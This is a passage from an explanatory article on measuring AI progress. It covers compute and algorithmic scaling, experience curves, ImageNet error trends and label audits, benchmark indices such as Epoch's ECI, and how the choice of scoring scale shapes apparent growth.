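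The reducible loss decays exponentially over time, so it still falls by less each year. If compute grew fivefold every year for ten years, it would increase almost ten million times, and the reducible loss would halve about four times.

The result also depends on compute continuing to grow exponentially. If a developer added the same amount of compute every year, each halving would take about 59 times as long as the one before.

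### If compute grows more slowly

If the growth rate g halves, compute takes twice as long to double. Compute that had grown fivefold a year would then grow about 2.24-fold (√5) a year. Without better algorithms, the half-life of the reducible loss would double from 2.5 to 5.1 years. If algorithms are also improving, the effect depends on whether they keep improving at the same pace.

| Scenario | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Half-life |
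|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep growing | 5× | 3× | 1.5 years |
| Compute growth halves | 2.24× | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Both growth rates halve | 2.24× | 1.73× | 3.0 years |
| Spending is flat, but chips get cheaper | 1.49× | 3× | 2.7 years |
| Compute stops growing | 1× | 3× | 3.7 years |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithms would slow down too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. They model algorithmic progress as

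dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where A is the efficiency of algorithms and E the compute spent on experiments. The constant β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. In the long run, A then grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If the growth of all research compute halves, so does the growth of effective compute, as in the third row of the table. If E stopped growing altogether, A would grow only as a power of time, and the reducible loss would no longer have a fixed half-life.

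They applied this model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast assumes that compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress. If the number of researchers also matters and keeps growing, a compute slowdown would delay progress less. The forecast also leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over enough of the research to speed it up.

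A developer with a fixed budget still benefits from cheaper chips and published methods. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers who both start with $1,000 to spend on a model. One keeps that budget fixed, while the other raises it 3.57-fold every year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. With a scaling exponent of 0.155, the reducible loss halves every 3.3 years for the developer with the fixed budget and every 1.7 years for the one with the growing budget.

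The gap between their losses is widest after about three years and then closes, even though the large developer is spending 336,000 times as much by year ten. But by then the large developer has halved its reducible loss about six times and the small developer only three times, and that difference keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* concludes more generally that one measure of performance can show rich and poor developers converging while a closely related one shows them diverging.

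### Wright's law and Moore's law

Economists had worked out the same combination for manufacturing decades earlier. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from data on aircraft, that the cost of making one unit is a power law in cumulative production, the total number made so far. This is Wright's law:

y = B·x^(−w)

where y is the unit cost, x the cumulative production, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. Economists also use "Moore's law" in a general sense, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. In 1979 Sahal pointed out that if cumulative production grows as e^(rt), Wright's law turns into a Moore-type law, with cost falling as e^(−wrt). Cumulative production plays the part of compute, and w that of the exponent a.

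*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated these rates for 51 products. The table shows four of its results, converted into percentages.

| Product | Growth in cumulative production, per year | Cost reduction per doubling of production | Yearly cost reduction implied by Wright's law | Actual yearly cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
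| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM memory chips | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The last two columns agree closely for three of the products, but this doesn't confirm Wright's law, because all the numbers in a row come from the same data. If production grows at a constant rate, the two columns must match, regardless of why the cost is falling.

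Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, and Moore's law, which relates it to time, forecast about equally well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested them on 62 technologies by fitting each law to the data up to some past year and forecasting the costs that followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law not far behind. The forecasts were similar because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so its logarithm rose almost linearly with time. Lafond and colleagues show that cumulative production also smooths out good and bad years, which makes the two laws even harder to tell apart.

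If production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same pace as before under Moore's law. The Second World War provided a test, because military demand raised American output at very different rates for different products. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes that production experience and progress unrelated to it contributed roughly similar shares of the fall in costs.

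In machine learning, compute, the number of researchers and the quality of methods have all risen together, so a chart of the best model in each year can't show which of them caused the improvement. Manufacturers have the same problem and can seldom run a controlled experiment to solve it, but machine learning researchers can train small and large models with the same method at the same time, as they do to measure scaling laws.

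### Linear, exponential or in between

The same progress can reasonably be called linear if ability is measured in halvings of the reducible loss. That measure is logarithmic in compute, so when compute grows fivefold a year, ability rises steadily by one halving every 2.5 years. Small improvements between releases are therefore not a sign of a plateau. Progress slows only as much as the growth in compute does. If spending levelled off and compute grew only through cheaper chips, at 49% a year, ability would rise about a quarter as fast, leaving aside any gains from algorithms.

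Computer chess ratings have risen at a steady rate for six decades, though most of the programs didn't use machine learning. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the programs' compute grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. At those rates, ratings would rise by about 34 points a year, close to the actual average of 37.6.

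Compute probably explains somewhat less of the improvement than this suggests, because newer programs also had better algorithms. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points, which would explain 28 points a year. Thompson and colleagues also found that weather forecasts, protein-structure predictions and Go programs each improved by a roughly fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

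Even in chess, progress is linear only when measured by rating. A gain of 37.6 points a year doubles the odds of beating a fixed opponent every 3.2 years.

If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, exponential growth in effective compute gives linear progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too. Genewein and colleagues expect either of these or "anything in-between". The table shows some of the possibilities when effective compute, C, starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year.

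| Ability as a function of C | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Shape over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ C | 1 | 5 | 10 | linear |
| (log₁₀ C)² | 1 | 25 | 100 | quadratic |
| C^0.17 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 50 | exponential |
| C | 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion | exponential |

After ten years, the quadratic curve is still twice as high as the slower exponential, which doesn't overtake it until about year 13. So knowing that growth is exponential doesn't help much in predicting a decade's progress unless we also know the rate.

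Scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) have recently risen quickly towards their maximums, which Genewein and colleagues take as a sign that ability has been growing faster than linearly. This is weak evidence because, even if ability grows linearly, a test score that follows an S-curve in ability will rise steeply in the middle of its range and then level off.

### A doubling time for the whole field

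Douglas and Verstyuk tried to measure the output of AI research as a whole. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents double about every ten years over the long run, while computing resources double about every two. To explain the gap, they used a production function, a formula economists use to relate output to the resources that go into it:

Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

In one model, output depends on productivity, computing power and the number of researchers. Computing power here means the total for all computers owned by American businesses, and the researchers are the computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States. If productivity and the number of researchers stay constant, each doubling of computing power raises output by only 15%, so output doubles once for every five doublings of computing power. Adding 10% more researchers would raise output by 8%, compared with 2% for adding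 10% more computing power.

Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on how American research and development firms divide the value they create, rather than fitting them to the trend. About 80% of that value goes to employees, and in a competitive market that share should equal the exponent on labour. They fitted only the height of each curve. The formula accounts for 93% of the variation in patents and 88% in papers, but only 66% to 79% in measures of AI performance. Any two quantities that rise for decades will fit each other fairly well, so these figures are weaker evidence for the formula than they appear.

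The performance measures also grew much faster than the formula predicts, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this is because AI's share of all computing power has risen, which their measure of K misses. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If K instead measures the compute used to train notable models, which doubled about every six months, the same exponent of 0.2 predicts that performance doubles every 2.5 years. The formula can therefore match the growth of either papers or performance, depending on which compute K measures.

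Douglas and Verstyuk built one of the fast-growing measures, an index based on 8,858 task-dataset pairs. For each day, they averaged the percentage improvements over earlier records, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries. They multiplied this average by the number of improvements that day, divided by the number of benchmarks added in the past year, and chained the daily results together like a stock-market index. The index is designed to reflect new benchmarks as well as better results on old ones.

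An index like this can keep doubling even if no ability does. Suppose accuracy on a benchmark rises from 50% to 90% in two years, and researchers then switch to a new benchmark where accuracy starts at 50% again. Chaining the gains multiplies the index by 1.8 every two years, so it doubles about every 2.4 years. This would happen even if each benchmark covered a different subject and was no harder than the last. The growth rate would depend on how often researchers changed benchmarks.

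Percentage gains in accuracy also measure improvement poorly. Going from 50% to 60% counts as a 20% gain, while going from 90% to 99% counts as only a 10% gain, even though it removes nine-tenths of the errors. The index is therefore better evidence of how productive the field has been than of how fast any particular ability has grown. Single benchmarks avoid the problem of changing tests, but their scores can't keep doubling.

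## What happened in image recognition

The best-known benchmark in image recognition is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Every year from 2010 to 2017, researchers entered programs in a contest that used 1,000 categories. They trained the programs on about 1.2 million images, and the organisers tested the programs on new images.

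Each photograph has one official label. A program's top-1 error is the share of test images for which its best guess doesn't match the label, and its top-5 error is the share for which none of its five best guesses match. Allowing five guesses makes the test fairer, because a photograph labelled "mouse" may also show a keyboard and a desk. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

### The winning error from 2010 to 2017

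| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Multiple of the previous year's error | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.91 | 2.4 |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 0.64 | 9.4 |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 0.71 | 4.7 |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 0.57 | 5.1 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 0.54 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.75 | 0.7 |

The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, the one for 2015 from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the last two from slides on the ImageNet website.

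Between 2011 and 2015, the error fell by a roughly constant factor each year. An exponential fitted to those five years multiplies the error by 0.62 a year, which halves it every 17 months, and every result lies within 14% of the curve. The curve fits poorly outside that period, giving an error of 44% for 2010, when the winner's was 28%, and 1.5% for 2017, when it was 2.25%. At the pace of 2015 to 2017, the error would have taken three years to halve. An exponential fitted to all eight years, with a half-life of 21 months, gives a value for 2015 that is more than a quarter too high, although it looks respectable on a semi-log plot.

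A change of method explains the break at the start. Most earlier entrants described each image with hand-designed measurements of its edges, textures and colours, and then trained a simple classifier on those measurements. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep neural network, now called AlexNet, directly on the pixels. It had 60 million weights and an error of 16.4%. The runner-up, which used the older approach, had an error of 26.2%, slightly higher than the previous year's winning error. Comparisons across those years aren't exact, because the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, but both 2012 entries were tested on the same images.

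The error fell by 29% to 46% in each of the next three years, as nearly all entrants switched to deep networks. After a one-off improvement, the old, slow trend would have resumed. The number of entries also grew, from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016 (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*). The best of 172 entries would usually beat the best of 29 even if the typical entry were no better.

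Progress was much less regular in another part of the contest, which required programs to mark an object's location as well as name it. The winning error fell by 12% to 20% in most years but by 64% in 2015, from about 25% to 9%.

The 2015 classification winner was also the first to beat the human error rate, usually rounded to 5%. That rate comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 with an error of 5.1%. More than a third of that person's mistakes came from confusing similar things, such as the contest's 120 or so breeds of dog. A second person, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12% on 258. At least one of the two was right on 97.6% of the 204 images they both labelled.

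### Accuracy since the contest

Researchers still report ImageNet results, now usually as top-1 accuracy on a public set of 50,000 images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists results up to 2019, and *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the best ones from 2022 and early 2023. The highest figure below is from *OmniVec* (2023), which describes a network trained on images, video, audio, text and 3D data.

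| Year | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 with extra images | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| 2022 | Best result cited by Chen and colleagues | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| November 2023 | OmniVec | 92.4% | 7.6% |

Top-1 error would take 4.4 years to halve at its 2015 to 2019 pace and 6.5 years at its 2019 to 2023 pace.

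Results from 2026 aren't directly comparable, because researchers worked under tighter restrictions. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a new best of 89.3% for linear probing, in which researchers freeze a trained network and train only a simple classifier on its output. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a network trained only on the contest's images, up from 85.5%.

Top-1 error had fallen more slowly than top-5 error even during the contest. It halved once between AlexNet and ResNet-152, from 43.6% to 21.8%, while the winning top-5 error halved twice. Some contest entries averaged the answers of several networks, which explains part of the difference.

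By 2023, even a large gain in efficiency added little accuracy. Chen and colleagues used an automated search to find a training method that cut the compute for pretraining some image models by up to a factor of five, but it raised the best accuracy by only 0.1 points.

### Wrong and incomplete labels

Beyer and colleagues asked whether the official labels were still a good measure of progress. Many photographs show several objects but have only one label. Some labels are wrong, such as "quill" for a feather boa, and a few categories are practically identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The researchers had a set of models propose labels, and kept the official one wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people then judged the proposals for each of the other 24,889 images. A model's guess counted as right if it matched any accepted label.

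By this standard, the official labels were right 90.0% of the time, and the two best models were right slightly more often. But wrong labels can't be the whole reason for the slowdown. If they were, the error should have fallen more steeply on the corrected labels than on the official ones. Between ResNet-152 and Noisy Student, it fell by 38% on the corrected labels and 47% on the official ones.

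Some of the apparent progress came from learning the labellers' habits. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but the Noisy Student model matched it 71% of the time.

A newer audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), found many more problems. Its seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images with help from models and judged about 12% of the official labels wrong. These include the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 categories, puts the share of such images at about 5%. Volkov and colleagues also found more than one valid label for a third of the images, compared with 11%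 to 22% in earlier audits. That share depends partly on how hard annotators look for small objects.

If 12% of the labels are wrong, a program that always named an object correctly could score at most 88% on the official labels. The best models score 91% or 92%, so they must be reproducing some of the mistakes. They can learn these mistakes because people labelled the training images in the same way. The highest score a model can reach depends on how predictable the mistakes are, and could be anywhere between 88% and 100%.

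Results for EVA-02, the strongest model in the audit, fit this explanation. By the new labels, it was wrong on 3.2% of the images whose official label the annotators accepted, and on 66% of those where they chose a different category. The relabeled images are also harder, so copying probably doesn't explain all the errors. Excluding images with no valid category, the corrected labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, but raised EVA-02's only from 91.3% to 91.4%.

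Even a few unguessable labels could explain the slowdown at the end of the contest. If no program could have matched the labels of 1% of the test images in five guesses, the reducible top-5 error would have fallen from 2.57% in 2015 to 1.25% in 2017, still halving about every 23 months. Nobody knows the true share, but Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on only 0.3% of a sample of 1,500 test images, far fewer than the later audits found in the public set.

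Bad labels also limit how much extra practice helps. Beyer and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-50, for 90, 270 and 900 passes through the training images, and its accuracy was 76.0%, 76.9% and 75.9%, respectively. They then removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels didn't match a stronger model's predictions, and let the network give several labels per image. With these changes, accuracy was 76.6% after 90 passes, 78.2% after 270 and 78.5% after 900. The last 630 passes no longer lowered accuracy, but they added only 0.3 points.

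### Newly collected photographs

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and co-authors tested whether years of work on ImageNet had made methods better at recognising images in general or only tuned them to the same test images. They made a new test set by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. Accuracy dropped by about 12 points, as Beyer and colleagues recount, but improvements on the old images carried over fully to the new ones, which is good evidence that the progress was real.

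Other researchers later traced the drop to an accidental bias in how Recht's team had selected the new images. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images are mislabelled too. The gap remained in 2023, when Chen and colleagues' model scored 88.3% on the old images and 81.2% on the new ones before any fine-tuning on ImageNet.

The same gain in percentage points can be a different proportional fall in error. If a model's error on the old images falls from 20% to 10%, it has halved. If its error on the new images falls from 32% to 22%, that is also a ten-point drop, but a reduction of less than a third. A half-life measured on one set of photographs may therefore not hold for another.

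### What more data and compute bought

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to the top-1 accuracy of over a hundred image models. It multiplies two fractions, one limited by compute and the other by data:

accuracy = σ(0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154 ln c) × σ(1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063 ln d)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and t is the number of years since 2012. Training compute c and the number of training images d are relative to AlexNet's. For AlexNet, the compute fraction is 0.71 and the data fraction is 0.86, which gives an accuracy of 61%.

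When both fractions are close to 1, the error is roughly the sum of two power laws, one in compute with an exponent of 0.154 and one in data with an exponent of 0.063. Halving the part due to limited compute takes about 90 times as much compute, close to the factor of 59 for language models. Halving the part due to limited data takes about 60,000 times as many images, which would mean about 77 billion images when starting from AlexNet's training set.

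The formula suggests another reason why progress slowed:

| Year | Compute, relative to AlexNet | Training images, relative to AlexNet | Predicted top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2022 | 10,000 | 1 | 14% |
| 2022 | 100 million | 1 | 13% |
| 2022 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

Together, ten years of better methods and 10,000 times the compute would remove almost two-thirds of the error. Most of the remaining error would be due to limited data, so another 10,000-fold increase in compute would remove little more than one percentage point, while 1,000 times as many images would remove four. These predictions are rough because the sample contained so little information about the effect of data that Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions to keep the estimates realistic.

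Direct experiments also show diminishing returns. In 2017 Chen Sun and co-authors found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images. In 2021 Xiaohua Zhai and co-authors studied vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to images, and found that their error follows a power law in compute that levels off.

In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and co-authors studied the accuracy of models trained on captioned images on individual concepts, such as one kind of animal. The returns were logarithmic here too. Linear gains in accuracy on a concept took exponentially more examples of it, and that many pictures of a rare animal may not exist.

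### Less compute for the same accuracy

The compute needed to reach a *fixed* accuracy has fallen quickly. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 published models and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu objected that this rate depends on the accuracy target chosen. They estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60%, but every three weeks for 88%. Older methods could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any newer method appears to need vastly less.

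They therefore calculated the rate from their formula. A year of better methods adds 0.159 inside the compute fraction, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed halves about every eight months. The estimate averaged over many resampled versions of the data is nine months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months.

The interval is so wide that, over eight years, its ends correspond to gains of 14-fold and more than 100 million-fold. Halving every nine months gives a gain of about 1,600-fold, and Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain lies inside the interval. The formula also assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they can't tell from their data whether the rate was constant.

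In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a summary of the same work, they attribute roughly 45% of progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. To calculate such shares, they replaced an older model's date, compute and data with a newer model's, one at a time, and averaged the effect of each change over all six possible orders. The shares vary a lot between pairs of models:

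| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

New methods mattered most in the early years, and larger budgets later. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy used modern techniques to update a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Its test error fell by more than half without extra data or compute.

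### Exponential inputs and slowing accuracy

Training compute for notable models of all kinds grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. If compute grew at that rate and algorithms improved at Erdil and Besiroglu's pace, the part of the error due to limited compute would halve every 1.8 years. The winning top-5 error halved every 1.9 years on average between 2010 and 2017. The match may be partly luck, since the formula describes top-1 rather than top-5 error, but it shows how exponential growth in compute and efficiency could have made error fall roughly exponentially while compute was the main limit.

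Accuracy never grew exponentially. The yearly gain in the winners' top-5 accuracy peaked at 9.4 points in 2012 and had fallen to 0.7 by 2017. From 2019 to 2023, top-1 accuracy rose by about one point a year.

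## How the choice of scale changes the curve

The winning top-5 error on ImageNet roughly halved every two years, while accuracy, which is 100% minus the error, rose by less and less. Other scales can change a curve even more. The table shows an imaginary model whose odds of answering a test question correctly triple every year.

| Year | Odds of a right answer | Accuracy | Error | Log-odds (base 3) |
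|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% | 96.4% | −3 |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 90% | −2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 75% | −1 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% | 1 |
| 5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 6 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3 |
| 7 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 4 |

The odds grow exponentially, their logarithm rises in a straight line, and accuracy follows an S-curve. The error hardly changes at first, then decays almost exponentially, falling to about a third of its previous value each year.

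Rescaling a score can turn any rising curve into any other rising curve. If a score has risen every year, replacing each value with the date on which the best model reached it gives a new score that rises in a straight line over time. Replacing each date t with 2^t gives a score that grows exponentially. Both new scores rank the models in the same order as the original, so we can't determine whether progress is exponential from a scale that only ranks models.

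Calling improvement "exponential" is meaningful only when the unit of measurement means something on its own. Two hours are twice as long as one, $2 million is twice as much as $1 million, and odds of 20 to 1 mean twice as many right answers for each wrong one as odds of 10 to 1, but an exam mark of 60 doesn't show twice as much knowledge as a mark of 30. Even hours measure only time, though, not ability. A beginner may need weeks for a problem that an expert solves in an hour, but few people would call the expert a hundred times as clever.

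### Accuracy, error and log-odds

Accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%. Error shows late gains more clearly, but its minimum may be above zero. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, are symmetric around 50%. In the table, going from 10% to 25% adds one unit, and so does going from 75% to 90%. The two steps may not require equal gains in ability, however, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

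Inverting a quantity also changes its curve. Novikov notes that an exponential learning curve becomes logistic, or S-shaped, when researchers record speed instead of time. For example, if the time a worker needs for a task falls exponentially from ten minutes towards one minute, the number of tasks per minute follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + 9e^(−kt)), where t is the amount of practice and k the rate of learning. Novikov considers such curves unnatural and recommends a different scale, although an employer who pays by the hour has good reason to measure speed.

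### Many tests on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years before the best models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining old and new tests into one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who modelled each result as

score = σ(α(C − D))

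where σ is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one show how far apart the two tests are. The formula contains neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't build in any trend over time.

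The table shows some of the results Epoch AI used in 2025. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has contest problems for strong high-school students, and FrontierMath has much harder problems.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
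| GPT-4.1 | 136 | – | 38% | 6% |
| o3 | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Each test measures differences between models over only part of the range of ability. Models were already scoring close to the maximum on GSM8K when GPT-4 solved its first few contest problems, and they were close to the maximum on the contest problems when FrontierMath scores began to rise.

Epoch AI set the size of a point arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Across those 20 points, the odds of a right answer rose about 90-fold on the contest problems and roughly 30-fold on FrontierMath. On the scale that Ho and colleagues originally used, the two models scored 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5's score is therefore 15% higher on one scale and 46% higher on the other, so a percentage growth rate for the index would be meaningless.

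Gaps between scores are supposed to be comparable. A rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, according to Epoch AI. But this depends on the choice of formula. Writing c for e^C and d for e^D turns the formula into

odds of a right answer = (c/d)^α

and every predicted score stays the same. If C rises in a straight line, c grows exponentially, and no benchmark result could favour one version over the other. Elo ratings and the odds of winning a game are related in the same way.

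The index becomes easier to interpret when one converts it into hours. Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and kept the rest to check it:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit was good (R² of 0.85). When the index launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on the index and an exponential in hours can therefore describe the same models.

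However, the hours come from benchmark tasks, which may be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons calculated from the index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted.

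### The index's change of pace

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the ECI scores of models that set a new record on release. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record for ordinary models rose by 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. In an analysis going back to December 2021, the rate increased from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, though the data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

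In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures had sped up, and two separate straight lines fitted those best. This suggests a single increase in pace rather than continuous acceleration. One of the four measures was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth in hours. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, ECI growth of 6 points a year would double it every ten months, and growth of 14 points a year would double it about every four months.

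That conversion is only approximate. If the logarithm of the time horizon always rose in proportion to the index, both would have accelerated by the same percentage at the same time. Epoch AI reports that the index accelerated by 90% but the time horizon by only 40%, and dates the time horizon's acceleration six months later.

Some of the acceleration may also come from the tests. Many benchmarks added since 2024 cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that developers train reasoning models for. The index assumes that one number describes a model's ability and that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. If newer tests favour newer models, or have differently shaped curves, the fitted curve can show faster progress than there was. Ho and colleagues did find differences between skills, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on a programming benchmark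 and lower on one that uses images.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record of 174 by November 2026. The line for reasoning models gives 168 for that month, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the new record is at the upper edge. The numbers may not be fully comparable, because Epoch AI has changed how it fits the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a difficulty with perfect scores. Log-odds are infinite at 100%, so a program has to substitute a slightly lower score, and the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9 if that score is 99.9% instead of 99%.

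### Jumps from pass-or-fail scoring

A scale can also make steady progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and co-authors, 2022) listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored.

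A test might give a point for a sum with a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it earns the point with probability p^10. Raising p from 50% to 80% raises the average score from 0.1% to 11%. The score is 60% when p is 95%, and 90% when p is 99%. If p rises gradually, a chart of the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

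Schaeffer and co-authors tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. The jumps largely disappeared when they counted the wrong symbols in each answer instead of requiring the whole answer to be correct. With more test questions, they found that even small models got the exact answer more often than chance would predict. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

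Wei objected that for many tasks only the exact answer matters, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. This is a good reason to keep the pass-or-fail score, but the partial score may still help predict the jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a harder problem in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores. Novikov, discussing the 2023 result, attributes the jump to the threshold "to a considerable extent", which allows that some jumps may be real.

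### How fewer errors make longer tasks possible

The same multiplication can turn a tiny gain in accuracy into a large gain in task length. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this to one half gives

n = ln 0.5/ln p

| Success per step | Error per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
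| 90% | 10% | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

For a small error ε = 1 − p, the length is about 0.693/ε, so halving the error doubles it. Going from 99% to 99.5% success per step adds half a percentage point of accuracy but increases the length from 69 steps to 138. If the error halves every H months, then

n ≈ (0.693/ε₀)·2^(t/H)

where ε₀ is the starting error and t the time in months. Exponential decay of the error per step therefore becomes exponential growth in task length, with a doubling time equal to the error's half-life. Steps are a unit that means something on its own, so this is more than a relabelling, provided that the assumptions hold.

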